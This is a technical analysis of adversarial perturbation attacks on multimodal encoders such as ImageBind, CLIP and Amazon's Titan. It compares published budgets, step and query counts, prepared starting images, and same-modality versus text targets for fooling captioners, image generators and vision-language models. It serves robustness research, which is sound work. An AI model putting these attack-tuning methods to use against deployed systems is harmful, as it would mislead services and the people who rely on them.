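The first-order formula gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that a low starting alignment protects thermal images, since a lower start increases the required rise. But the effect it predicts is much too small. Thermal images started 0.036 lower than photographs, and at the rate the photographs gained alignment over the first level, an extra budget of about 0.07/255 would make up for the lower start. The actual difference in budget was about 31/255.

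Their other explanation was that thermal images have one channel instead of three. With a third as many values, sensitivity would be three times lower if the gradient entries stayed the same size, and only 1.7 times lower if it followed the square-root pattern of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The measured difference in sensitivity between photographs and thermal images was about 33-fold at 1/255, and about 17-fold in the budget needed for a rise of 0.20. Correcting for the larger factor, three, still leaves a difference of roughly 6- to 11-fold, which probably comes from the thermal encoder itself.

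The best support for the conjecture is that the three sets of images ranked in the same order by alignment at the start and at 16/255, with ImageBind's photographs first, AudioCLIP's photographs second and the thermal images last. But AudioCLIP's photographs started only 0.014 above the thermal images and finished 0.36 above them, so something other than starting alignment must account for most of the final difference.

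The audio results contradict the conjecture as a general rule. ImageBind's sounds had the lowest starting alignments in the study, 0.011 with labels and 0.025 with captions, yet they reached 0.913 and 0.958. AudioCLIP's sounds started higher, but their average never reached 0.5. Within each encoder, the captions started and finished higher than the labels, as the conjecture predicts, but the difference is small, and the captions and labels came from different datasets. These figures cannot show how much protection a low start gives, because the audio and image budgets have different units, but they show that a low start doesn't prevent an embedding from getting close to its target.

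### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover more encoders, but they usually report attack success at a few fixed budgets and leave out the starting alignment. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often ImageBind and LanguageBind still chose the correct label under attack.

| Encoder and input | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
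|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, photographs | 73.1% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| ImageBind, sounds | 57.1% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| ImageBind, thermal images | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| LanguageBind, photographs | 75.4% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| LanguageBind, sounds | 94.7% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| LanguageBind, thermal images | 80.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 16.2% |

Most of these attacks succeed with any wrong label, so they need less budget than an attack with a chosen target. The thermal images again seem the most robust. Oddly, though, quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered ImageBind's thermal accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If the encoder were merely less sensitive, the larger budget should have fooled it much more often, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, who searched for longer and fooled it on every thermal image at 8/255. Liao and colleagues used only two of their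 four attack methods on thermal images, because the others need more than two labels. The remaining accuracy may therefore reflect a weak search more than a robust encoder.

Attack strength can also matter with other inputs. Lu tested LanguageBind on the same collection of environmental sounds with a single attack method, and 14% of the labels were still correct at 4/255, compared with 4% for Liao and colleagues. The two studies divided the recordings differently, but the difference in accuracy is more likely due to Liao and colleagues using a stronger attack.

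*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested targeted attacks on ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, an encoder for images, text and audio. The main experiments used a budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the subject of the target text but not its exact wording. The table compares perturbations aimed at one guessed wording with perturbations aimed at several.

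| Task and target | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, one wording | 77% | 95% | 90% |
| ImageNet labels, several wordings | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| COCO caption search, one wording | 20% | 29% | 10% |
| COCO caption search, several wordings | 71% | 87% | 31% |

At the same perturbation budget ε, success ranges from 10% to 100%. Many of the failures when targeting one wording cannot be due to ε, since targeting several wordings succeeded within the same budget. The perturbed input's embedding can reach that of the guessed text and still be too far from that of the text the system uses. In the search task, captions on the same subject varied more than label texts did, so one guess was less likely to represent the rest.

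One-PEACE was the hardest to attack in both versions of the search task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues link this to its more widely spread embeddings, but acknowledge that their measurements of spread do not isolate the modality gap. They also prove a theorem in which a wider gap keeps a perturbed input further from its targets if the input must stay close to ordinary images. The theorem assumes the embedding can move freely and includes neither ε nor the encoder's gradient, so it cannot predict a budget.

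Their results also show that the budget an attack appears to need depends on the experiment. For photographs on ImageBind, they report about 42% to 48% success at 2/255, whereas the earlier study's rate was 93% at half that budget. For sounds, attacks at a budget of 0.01 with one wording succeeded 9% of the time on ImageBind and 4% on AudioCLIP, compared with 67% and 98% in the earlier study on the same collection. The unknown wording explains some of the difference, and the newer study also allowed far fewer optimisation steps.

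Robust fine-tuning shows the effect of sensitivity more clearly, because it can change how the encoder responds to perturbations while leaving the starting distance nearly the same. The first stage of Lu's defence trains the image encoder to keep a perturbed image's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The text encoder stays frozen, so a clean photograph should remain about as far from any text as before. Training at 2/255 raised LanguageBind's accuracy under attack from 9% to 42% at that budget and from 3% to 16% at 4/255. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 74% to 71%.

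A second stage raised accuracy under attack to 57% and 28%, but it trains on the correct labels and may also change the distances between images and texts. The results for thermal images are weak evidence because accuracy was exactly 90% without an attack and at both budgets, and the test set seems to have contained only 20 images, ten for each label.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report targeted attacks on a version of CLIP with similar training. With one guessed wording, attacks on ImageNet labels succeeded 11% of the time at 8/255, 45% at 16/255 and 69% at 32/255. On XmediaNet, a second image collection, the success rates at the same three budgets were 22%, 80% and nearly 100%. The defence seems to have raised the necessary budget without removing the vulnerability, but the increase is hard to quantify because there are no figures for the same CLIP model before the training.

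In November 2026, Sawai and Zhou reported that all 100 of their ImageBind photographs reached target alignments of 0.3 to 0.7 within a perturbation budget of 32/255. Even the photographs that started farthest from the target reached 0.7, which is more than twice the typical alignment for a correct label. But they tested only this one, generous budget, so the result doesn't show how small a budget would have been enough.

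### A test that separates distance from sensitivity

None of these studies reports the starting distance, the gradient size and the smallest successful budget for the same pairs. A correlation between distance and success is weak evidence without the other measurements. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, April 2026) tested harmful instructions shown as text in images and found correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 between embedding distance and attack success across font sizes. However, text too small to read could both increase the distance and make the attack fail.

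A sound test starts with several hundred pairs of clean inputs and targets for one encoder. For each pair, the evaluator records the starting alignment a_0, the alignment a* that would count as reaching the target, and the sensitivity S at the clean input. The encoder should not have been trained on these inputs, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient sizes differ strikingly between training data and new data.

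The evaluator then uses binary search to look for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Every trial needs the same number of steps and random restarts, or differences in search effort will look like differences in robustness. The range should extend below 1/255, since attacks on ImageBind had already succeeded for 93% of photographs at that budget. Pairs for which the attack succeeds at the lowest budget or fails at the highest should stay in the analysis as "at most" or "at least" values, because dropping them would remove the most and least vulnerable inputs.

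Taking logarithms turns the first-order estimate into a regression:

$$\log\varepsilon_{\min}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(a^*-a_0)+\beta_2\log S+\text{error}$$

If the estimate were exact, β_0 would be 0, β_1 would be 1 and β_2 would be −1. A β_1 near 0 would mean the starting distance makes little difference to the budget for that encoder. A β_2 much closer to 0 than to −1 would mean the gradient at the clean input poorly predicts the encoder's response further along the path, as it did for the thermal images. For a classifier, the lead the target has to overcome should replace a* − a_0, and S should be the sensitivity of that lead.

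The number of pairs matters because starting distances vary little. For ImageBind's photographs, the required rise is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 25%. Suppose that budgets also typically vary by a factor of 2 in either direction for other reasons. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error of β_1 would then be about 0.28, small enough to distinguish a β_1 of 1 from 0 but not from 0.6. With 400 pairs, it would be about 0.14. Pairs that share an image or a target are not independent, so the standard error must be calculated in a way that allows for this.

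Using several targets for each image helps to isolate the effect of distance, because the image's texture and contrast stay the same. To isolate the effect of sensitivity, the evaluator can first check that robust fine-tuning barely moves an encoder's clean embeddings, then compare results for the same pairs on the original and fine-tuned versions. Comparing photographs with thermal images isolates neither effect, because the encoder, the number of input values and the starting distance all differ.

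## Optimisation steps and queries

The budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, while the step count is the number of times the search updates it. A search can reach the limit of a large budget in a few steps, or take thousands of steps to adjust a perturbation within a small one.

### The fewest steps that use a budget

Projected gradient descent usually follows only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount η (the step size) at each step. Starting from the clean image, the search therefore needs at least

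$$n_{\min}=\left\lceil \varepsilon/\eta \right\rceil$$

steps to use the whole budget, where the brackets mean rounding up. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, used a step size of 0.01. A budget of 16/255 is about 0.063, so seven steps are enough to use it, yet they allowed 3,000. Sawai and Zhou began with steps of ε/4, which can use the budget in four steps, and allowed 7,500.

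The remaining steps mostly reverse earlier choices. The gradient changes as the embedding moves, so it may later help to lower a pixel value that the first steps raised. Smaller steps allow finer corrections, and Sawai and Zhou gradually reduced their step size to ε/100. With a fixed step of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, one step exceeds the whole range from −ε to +ε, so the search can only switch each value between its two limits.

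### Why the last part of the path is slow

The size of the gradient depends on the angle between the embedding and its target. Let z be the input's embedding before scaling to length 1, t the target embedding with length 1, and θ the angle between them. The target alignment is A = z · t / ‖z‖, and differentiating it with respect to z gives

$$\nabla_z A=\frac{t}{\|z\|}-\frac{(z\cdot t)\,z}{\|z\|^3}=\frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(t-\cos\theta\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)$$

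The expression in brackets is the part of t at right angles to z, and its length is sin θ. Therefore

$$\|\nabla_z A\|=\frac{\sin\theta}{\|z\|}$$

| Alignment | Angle | sin θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (unmatched image and label in ImageBind) | 85° | 1.00 |
| 0.29 (matched image and label in ImageBind) | 73° | 0.96 |
| 0.77 | 40° | 0.64 |
| 0.955 | 17° | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |

Unmatched pairs from different modalities start near 90 degrees apart, where the gradient is largest. The gradient shrinks toward zero as the embedding approaches the target, so optimisation need not be slow at first, even from a wide angle, but it is usually slow near the target.

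If an attacker could move the embedding directly by small plain gradient steps of rate γ, each step would reduce the angle by about γ sin θ/‖z‖². Treating the length of z as constant, the number of steps from angle θ₀ to angle θ₁ would be

$$n\approx\frac{\|z\|^2}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\tan(\theta_0/2)}{\tan(\theta_1/2)}$$

By this formula, reaching an alignment of 0.999 takes only about 2% more steps from 90 degrees than from 85. Starting at 73 degrees, the typical angle between an ImageBind photograph and its correct label, takes only 6% fewer steps than starting at 85. The starting angle matters much more when the target angle is close to it. Reaching 73 degrees takes about 40% more steps from 90 degrees than from 85.

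Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) ran such a simulation in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, using 500 pairs of vectors in about 20 dimensions. They varied the starting angle and the vectors' length, and counted the gradient steps until the average cosine exceeded 0.999. The starting angle noticeably affected the number of steps only near 180 degrees, whereas increasing the vectors' length could slow convergence without limit.

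The effect of length does not apply directly to attacks on an encoder. If an encoder's last layer doubled every output, z would be twice as long but would also change twice as much for a given change in any pixel. Each image's cosine and its gradient with respect to the pixels would stay the same, so a long raw embedding is not a sign of robustness.

The shrinking gradient also explains only part of the slowdown in real attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments at 16/255 that stopped at different points.

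| Encoder | No attack | After 200 steps | After 7,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.089 | 0.768 | 0.955 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.067 | 0.505 | 0.784 |

For ImageBind, the average gain in alignment per step was about 130 times smaller after step 200 than before it, while sin θ fell only by a factor of about three over the whole path. For AudioCLIP, the gain per step was nearly 60 times smaller. The budget is probably the main cause of the slowdown, because once most pixel values have reached their limits, the search can improve alignment only by moving some of them back. These ratios are rough because the two experiments may have used different step sizes.

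### Iteration limits are not requirements

Limits on optimisation steps and queries vary widely between studies. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) sets one of the lowest, and tests CLIP and two versions that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations.

| Study | Type of search | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full access | 7,500 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transfer from other encoders | 300 steps |
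| Zhang and colleagues | Queries without gradients | 100,000 queries |
| Sawai and Zhou | Full access | 7,500 steps |
| Dou and colleagues | Full access | 3,000 steps |
| *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* | Full access | 20 steps |

An attack can succeed well before it reaches the step limit that researchers set. In Zhang and colleagues' 200-step experiment, both ImageBind and AudioCLIP gave every perturbed image the attacker's label. For that criterion and budget, the 7,500-step limit is at least 37 times the number of steps the attack needed. An evaluator who reported the limit as the steps required would make the encoder look much safer than it is.

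The learning rate also affects the number of steps. Salman and colleagues matched images to texts in about 40,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.001, and in about 8,000 with a rate of 0.09. They plotted alignment against steps for one typical ImageBind example. The cosine rose steadily and the average pixel change grew with it, although the loss occasionally jumped. A single example cannot show how the number of steps varies between inputs.

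An encoder can look robust when the attack is limited to very few steps. The 20-step attack used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each update, with a learning rate of 0.01 and budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. Adam typically changes a value by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 20 steps can change it by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest budget is about 0.25, so the attack may run out of steps before it can use all of it.

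### Inputs that miss a high alignment

Sawai and Zhou report that all 100 of their ImageBind images reached an alignment of 0.7 within the step limit, but not how many failed to reach 0.8 or 0.9. Their image-search results put an upper limit on the failures at each level, because they counted any image that missed the level as unsuccessful.

| Alignment level | Success, alignment only | Most images that can have missed the level | Success, joint objective | Most images that can have missed the level |
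|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 37 | 52% | 48 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 43 | 2% | 98 |

The joint objective rewards alignment with the target but also keeps the embedding toward the image side of the modality axis, which is the direction from one modality's mean embedding to another's. The sudden fall from 52% to 2% is probably due to images that never reached 0.9, since the search had worked for about half of them at 0.8.

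More steps might not have helped. The joint objective gives position a weight of 0.4, so for a target t and modality axis ĝ, the best direction for an embedding of length 1 is t − 0.4ĝ. Its cosine with the target can be as low as

$$\sqrt{1-0.4^2}\approx0.92$$

and stays below 0.93 if the target's coordinate along the axis is between 0 and 0.6. Even an embedding that could move freely would therefore settle only slightly above 0.9. A missed level can come from the objective as well as from the step limit, the budget or the encoder.

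### The number of queries without gradients

For their attacks with query-only access, Zhang and colleagues used a random search called the Square attack. At 16/255, the searches stopped after an average of 18,942 queries on ImageBind and 4,112 on AudioCLIP.

AudioCLIP's images started slightly further from their targets than ImageBind's, yet the attack needed less than a quarter as many queries. Part of the reason is that a lower alignment was enough for AudioCLIP's classifier. If the images started at the same average alignments as in the experiments with full access, the attack raised the average by about 0.10 in AudioCLIP and 0.17 in ImageBind. On that basis, each 0.01 of alignment took about 400 queries in AudioCLIP and 1,100 in ImageBind, so the random search also made progress more easily against AudioCLIP's encoder.

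When Zhang and colleagues ran the ImageBind search for all 100,000 queries, alignment reached only 0.37. Progress per query was about seven times slower after the typical stopping point than before it. The angle was still 69 degrees, where sin θ is 0.93, so the gradient had shrunk too little to explain the slowdown. Random changes probably become less likely to help once the search has found the easy improvements.

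### A prepared start against Titan

The best evidence that a closer start helps comes from Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Amazon's Titan. They compared clean and prepared starting images, using 50 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Starting image | Success | Average queries | Cost per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 20,919 | $125.51 |
| Prepared on public encoders | 42% | 18,019 | $108.11 |

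The prepared start cut the average number of queries by 14%. The number of successful images rose only from 15 to 21. If the two groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +31 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. About 3% of the prepared images fooled Titan without any further search.

The published costs also seem to leave out most of the failures. Each cost is the average number of queries multiplied by 100 images and by Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query. But 70% of the attacks from clean images failed. If those searches had run to the limit of 100,000 queries, the average would have been above 70,000, so either the average covers only successful attacks or the failed searches stopped early. If all the failures ran to the limit, the costs per 100 images would be about $458 and $393, or roughly $15 and $9 per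 success.

### Nearer start or shared features?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prepared images helped because they began closer to their targets in Titan's embedding space, but they don't report the images' starting alignments. They also conjecture that Titan may be partly based on CLIP. In that case, the perturbation might already contain patterns that Titan responds to, which could make further progress easier even if the images started no closer to their targets.

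*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the prepared start and tested it on image classifiers. On ImageNet, the prepared start cut the average number of queries per success from 18,797 to 14,430 with one search method and from 44,354 to 30,089 with another. Most of the saving remained after excluding images that fooled the target model immediately, so even failed transfers were useful starting points.

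Similarity between the models made a large difference. The next table shows how much prepared starts reduced the number of queries on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with the two search methods. The robust models were trained on perturbed images.

| Model under attack | Start prepared on ordinary models | Start prepared on robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% and 69% | 36% and 31% |
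| Robust | 4% and 1% | 21% and 32% |

Suya and colleagues attribute this pattern to the different image features that ordinary and robust models use. However, a starting image prepared on a similar model may also be closer to the goal. Against the robust model, 41% of the images prepared on robust models succeeded without any search, compared with 10% of those prepared on ordinary models. The experiment therefore supports a role for shared features but does not separate it from the effect of starting closer to the goal.

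Another of their results supports the explanation based on distance. They ranked starting images by the robust model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the attacker's goal. When they attacked the images with the lowest loss first, they obtained ten new successes in an average of 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order. The relationship is strong, but the loss measures distance in a classifier's output, not between embeddings. The model may also be unusually sensitive to images with a low loss.

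*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a larger benefit on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. At a budget of 16/255, starting from a perturbation made with CLIP reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. A service that blocked customers after 1,000 queries would not have stopped the easier half of the attacks, even though the average is well above that limit.

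An evaluator could separate the two explanations, distance and shared features, by comparing starting images with the same alignment on the encoder under attack. Some would be made using public encoders and others by an earlier query search on the encoder under attack. If both groups needed similar numbers of further queries, distance would be the better explanation. If the images made using public encoders needed fewer, shared features would probably be helping.

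### Steps against starting distance

No published study appears to measure how the number of steps varies with starting distance for a multimodal encoder under a fixed budget. Draganov and colleagues measure the relationship directly in a simulation, but its vectors move freely, without an encoder or pixel limits. Sawai and Zhou find the first step at which each image reaches each alignment level, but they report only how the downstream systems then behaved.

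Dou and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In tests on ImageBind, they gave ImageNet photographs either a text target or an image of the same subject. Average alignment started at 0.03 for the text targets and 0.42 for the image targets, and reached 0.72 and 0.77 after 3,000 steps at 4/255. The image targets' lead shrank from about 23 degrees to about 4. This fits the prediction that the starting alignment matters little when the final alignment is much higher. However, the targets also differed in kind, and the final alignments do not show how many steps either search needed to reach a given level.

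An evaluator can collect the missing data by recording the first step at which each input reaches each of several alignment levels, using the same budget and step size throughout. Inputs that never reach a level should be recorded as "more than the step limit" for that level.

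## Same-modality targets and the position of the embedding

An attacker who wants a photograph's embedding to resemble a text's can instead target the embedding of an image that shows what the text describes. The input and target then lie in the same region of the space, so most of the modality gap no longer adds to the starting distance. In ImageBind, Zhang, Suya and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.292 between two images, compared with 0.014 between an image and a text. Starting from a higher similarity only slightly reduces the perturbation needed. But the choice of target also changes where the embedding ends up, and some downstream systems are very sensitive to its position.

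### Replacing the text with a picture

Dou and colleagues call this approach CrossFire. They used an image generator to turn the phrase "A huge tiger" into a picture, and an audio generator to turn "A tiger is barking" into a sound. They perturbed 100 files from each of four image collections and two sound collections. The target was either the generated picture or sound, or the phrase itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

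To judge the result, they passed each perturbed embedding to BindDiffusion, a network that generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. An attack counted as a success if a classifier labelled the generated picture "A tiger" rather than one of nine other animals. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs.

| Budget | Alignment with the text | Alignment with the picture | Success, text target | Success, picture target |
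|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 19% | 23% |
| 4/255 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 48% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 49% | 93% |
| 16/255 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 51% | 98% |
| 32/255 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 57% | 99% |

Cosine similarity to the target was initially 0.39 higher for the picture than for the text. This difference fell to 0.09 at a budget of 1/255 and 0.04 at 16/255. The smallest budget, a change of one colour level per value, turned the embeddings about 32 degrees toward the text in the text-target attack but only 15 degrees toward the picture in the picture-target attack, which closed nearly three quarters of the angular gap. At larger budgets, the picture-target attack still ended 4 to 8 degrees closer to its target.

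The two alignment columns refer to different targets, so equal values do not mean equal progress. In an example from Dou and colleagues, a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine of 0.67 with the generated picture and 0.29 with the phrase. They attribute CrossFire's success to the picture being a closer stand-in for a real tiger than the phrase is. But unrelated photographs are also closer to the picture, at 0.42, than to the phrase, at 0.03. To match the real tiger's score, an attack that starts from an unrelated photograph has to raise the cosine by 0.25 if the target is the picture and by 0.26 if it is the phrase.

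By that standard, the text target was easier to reach. At 1/255, the attack had raised alignment with the text by 0.52, twice the increase needed. Alignment with the picture had risen by 0.22 and was still just short of the real tiger's score. The comparison uses only one tiger photograph, but it agrees with the earlier result that the offset between modalities cancels out of the margin between matched and unmatched pairs.

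### Why success differed more than alignment

The difference in the generated pictures must then come mainly from where the embeddings ended up. The phrase has a cosine of only 0.29 with the real tiger photograph, which puts them 73 degrees apart. An embedding with an alignment of 0.93 with the phrase is within 22 degrees of it, so it is at least 51 degrees from the photograph, and their cosine is at most about 0.62. With the picture as the target, an embedding with an alignment of 0.97 can have a cosine of up to 0.83 with the photograph.

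The embedding's position matters because an embedding close to a text's is probably unlike most of those BindDiffusion's generator learned from. The generator was designed for CLIP's embeddings, and it works with ImageBind because ImageBind reuses CLIP's image encoder.

However, the size of CrossFire's advantage is uncertain. The main experiments used only one target phrase for images and one for sounds, and choosing among ten labels is an easy test. The text-target attack did worse than in its original evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, who gave each photograph a random target and also used a budget of 16/255. Their classifier ranked the target first for 64% of the generated pictures and in the top five for 92%. Dou and colleagues ran a shorter search and worded the text differently, and either change could have lowered their figure of 51%.

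They did test a more complex phrase, "A dog is playing ball", against nine labels for other things a dog might do. At 16/255, the picture target still did better, succeeding 56% of the time against 26% for the text target. But both rates were little more than half those for the tiger, even though the alignments, 0.96 and 0.94, had hardly changed. Evidently, a high cosine with the target does not guarantee that the generated picture will contain every element of the target.

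In the sound results, the advantage of same-modality targets does not seem to come from the starting distance. On AudioCaps, the text and sound targets started at almost the same alignment, 0.17 and 0.19. At a budget of 0.01, alignment reached 0.28 with the text and 0.73 with the sound, and the success rates were 19% and 87%. But these figures need to be replicated independently. With sound targets, Dou and colleagues report the same alignments and picture success rates for AudioCLIP as for ImageBind, to two decimal places at every budget. Two different encoders are very unlikely to agree so closely. Dou and colleagues also report an alignment of 0.94 with a text in AudioCLIP, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that average alignment in that encoder levelled off below 0.5.

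### When the system compares images with text

In an older study, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs a random COCO caption as its target. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they aimed either at the caption or at a picture generated from it. In one version of CLIP, the photographs' average cosine similarity to their target captions was 0.142 before the attack. Aiming at the captions raised it to 0.570, but aiming at the generated pictures raised it only to 0.302, slightly below the generated pictures' own average of 0.313.

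The picture targets did better than the text targets when Zhao and colleagues gave the perturbed photographs to other models and asked what the images showed, even though they look much less effective when judged by cosine with the text. The next table gives the similarity between each model's answer and the target caption, averaged over several CLIP text encoders.

| Model | Clean photograph | Text target | Picture target |
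|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

Neither target changed LLaVA's answers much. These were also transfer attacks, so the results depend on both the embedding's position and how well each perturbation carries over to another model. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the text-target attack overfits when it directly maximises similarity between image and text.

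The order reverses when the downstream system matches images against text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried both picture-target methods in their tests with unfamiliar wordings. The table averages the results over their three encoders, with two image collections for each task.

| Target | Average success, classification | Average success, text-to-image search |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, CrossFire's method | 35% | 0% |
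| Picture, Zhao and colleagues' method | 37% | 0% |
| Text | 93% | 46% |

The modality gap can explain this pattern, and here it helps an attacker who uses a text target. An image perturbed toward the text can score higher with it than any genuine photograph does, as the cosine of 0.570 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests. If the target is a picture, the perturbed image can at best score about as well as that picture, so in a search it has no advantage over genuine matches. In classification, it only has to score higher with the target label than with the other labels, as genuine pictures often do.

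Even so, a success rate of zero in all six search settings is surprisingly low. The attack optimized the perturbation for only 100 steps, so some of the images may not have come very close to their target pictures. Classification success also varied widely around its average. On ImageNet, CrossFire's success ranged from 13% with ImageBind to 53% with LanguageBind.

### Position along the modality axis

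CrossFire changes the target and the embedding's final position at the same time. In their GapAttack experiments, Sawai and Zhou kept the text target and varied the position. They measured position along the modality axis, which here runs from images to texts:

$$\hat g=\frac{m_{\text{text}}-m_{\text{image}}}{\|m_{\text{text}}-m_{\text{image}}\|},\qquad p(z)=z\cdot\hat g$$

A higher p means the embedding z lies further toward the text side. Clean images occupy a narrow band on this axis, with a standard deviation of 5.3% of the centroid distance in CLIP and 11.7% in ImageBind.

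A cosine with the target leaves the position largely open. If the alignment is α and the target's own position is b, the embedding can lie anywhere in the range

$$\alpha b\;\pm\;\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the earlier CLIP illustration, where the centroid distance is 0.82, the average image is at −0.38 on this axis and the average text is at +0.43. An embedding with an alignment of 0.5 to a text at +0.43 can lie anywhere from −0.56 to nearly 1, which includes both averages. This range narrows as alignment rises, and above about 0.67 it no longer includes the images' average position.

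The illustration seems realistic when compared with Sawai and Zhou's results. They subtracted each embedding's cosine with the image mean from its cosine with the text mean and obtained about −0.46 for clean images and +0.52 for text targets. The illustration gives −0.47 and +0.49.

To compare positions at equal alignment, they ran two versions of the attack on the same pairs of images and targets, with the same budget of 32/255. One version maximised only alignment, which tended to move the embedding toward the text side. The other also favoured the image side, just strongly enough that perturbed images at an alignment of 0.5 had the same average position as clean ones. As in their other tests, they used the first perturbed image to reach each alignment level and counted images that never reached it as failures.

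### Captions, generated pictures and search results

Sawai and Zhou attacked 350 photographs on CLIP and tested two captioners trained on image embeddings, one with COCO and the other with Conceptual Captions. As a control, they also pushed the embedding along a random direction instead of the modality axis.

| Version of the attack | COCO captioner | Conceptual Captions captioner |
|---|---|---|
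| Alignment only | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Alignment, favouring the image side | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| Alignment, with a random direction | 37.1% | 48.6% |

The difference of 13.4 percentage points for the COCO captioner is too large to be due to chance with 350 photographs. The control shows that an arbitrary extra push does not help. Doubling the push toward the image side gave a lower peak than the original, so the best position seems to be near ordinary images rather than as far from the texts as possible. All three versions succeeded in classification at least 99.7% of the time, so a classifier would not have revealed these differences.

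Each of these percentages is the success rate at the alignment level that worked best for that version, chosen after the experiment, so they don't compare the versions at equal alignment. The ImageBind results, from 100 photographs, do compare the versions at the same levels. "Image side" again means the version that favours the image side.

| Alignment | Captions, alignment only | Captions, image side | Generated pictures, alignment only | Generated pictures, image side | Image search, alignment only | Image search, image side |
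|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 24% | 24% | 30% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 47% | 57% | 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% | 69% | 82% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 51% | 80% | 84% | 50% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 56% | 81% | 90% | 62% | 53% |

The image side did better at every alignment level for both captions and generated pictures. The largest difference was for generated pictures at an alignment of 0.5, where the success rate was 82% against 69%. If the two groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 25 percentage points. Most of the other differences are too small to be convincing on their own. Because the same photographs appear at every level, five results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

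Image search showed no consistent benefit. The image side did better at three of the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, worse at five and equally well at one. This fits the argument of Chowers and colleagues about offsets and rankings. The real photographs in the search all have nearly the same position on the axis, so moving the perturbed image along it should barely affect their order. Captioners and image generators don't rank candidates, so the move can still change their output.

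Success did not rise steadily with alignment either. For ImageBind's captions, the alignment-only version fell from 48% at 0.6 to 45% at 0.7, a difference of only three photographs. On CLIP, the version that favours the image side did best at an alignment of 0.5 or 0.6 in every captioning test, although Sawai and Zhou tested levels up to 1.0. The limit of about 0.67 in the illustration may explain this, because closer alignment would force the embedding away from the position of ordinary images. But success at the highest levels is also lower because some images never reached them and counted as failures.

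Placing an embedding among the image embeddings is not enough by itself. CrossFire's targets are images, so its embeddings should also end up there, yet GapAttack beat it in all four captioning tests on CLIP. Sawai and Zhou note that CrossFire's alignment values are on a different scale because they measure closeness to a generated image.

### A captioner trained on text

One simple explanation is that a captioner works best on embeddings from the region it was trained on. If so, a captioner trained on text embeddings should favour the text side. There is some reason to expect this, because *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) found that the gap significantly affects caption quality when such a captioner is given image embeddings at inference.

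Sawai and Zhou tested the prediction with TextCap, a captioner they trained on CLIP's text embeddings. They compared the image side with a version of the attack that favours the text side and places the embeddings close to those of real texts.

| Captioner | Image side | Text side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, trained on images | 57.4% | 36.0% | 21.4 points |
| Conceptual Captions, trained on images | 64.9% | 38.6% | 26.3 points |
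| TextCap, trained on text | 72.0% | 57.4% | 14.6 points |

The text side did worse for all three captioners, including TextCap. The difference was smallest for TextCap, so familiarity with a region may still play a part, but it cannot be the main reason for the image side's advantage.

The training method might make TextCap less sensitive to position. Developers often add random noise to the text embeddings when training this kind of captioner, and *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) describes the resulting captioners as better at handling embeddings that do not come from text. If TextCap was trained with such noise, that could explain similar results for the two sides, but not better results for images.

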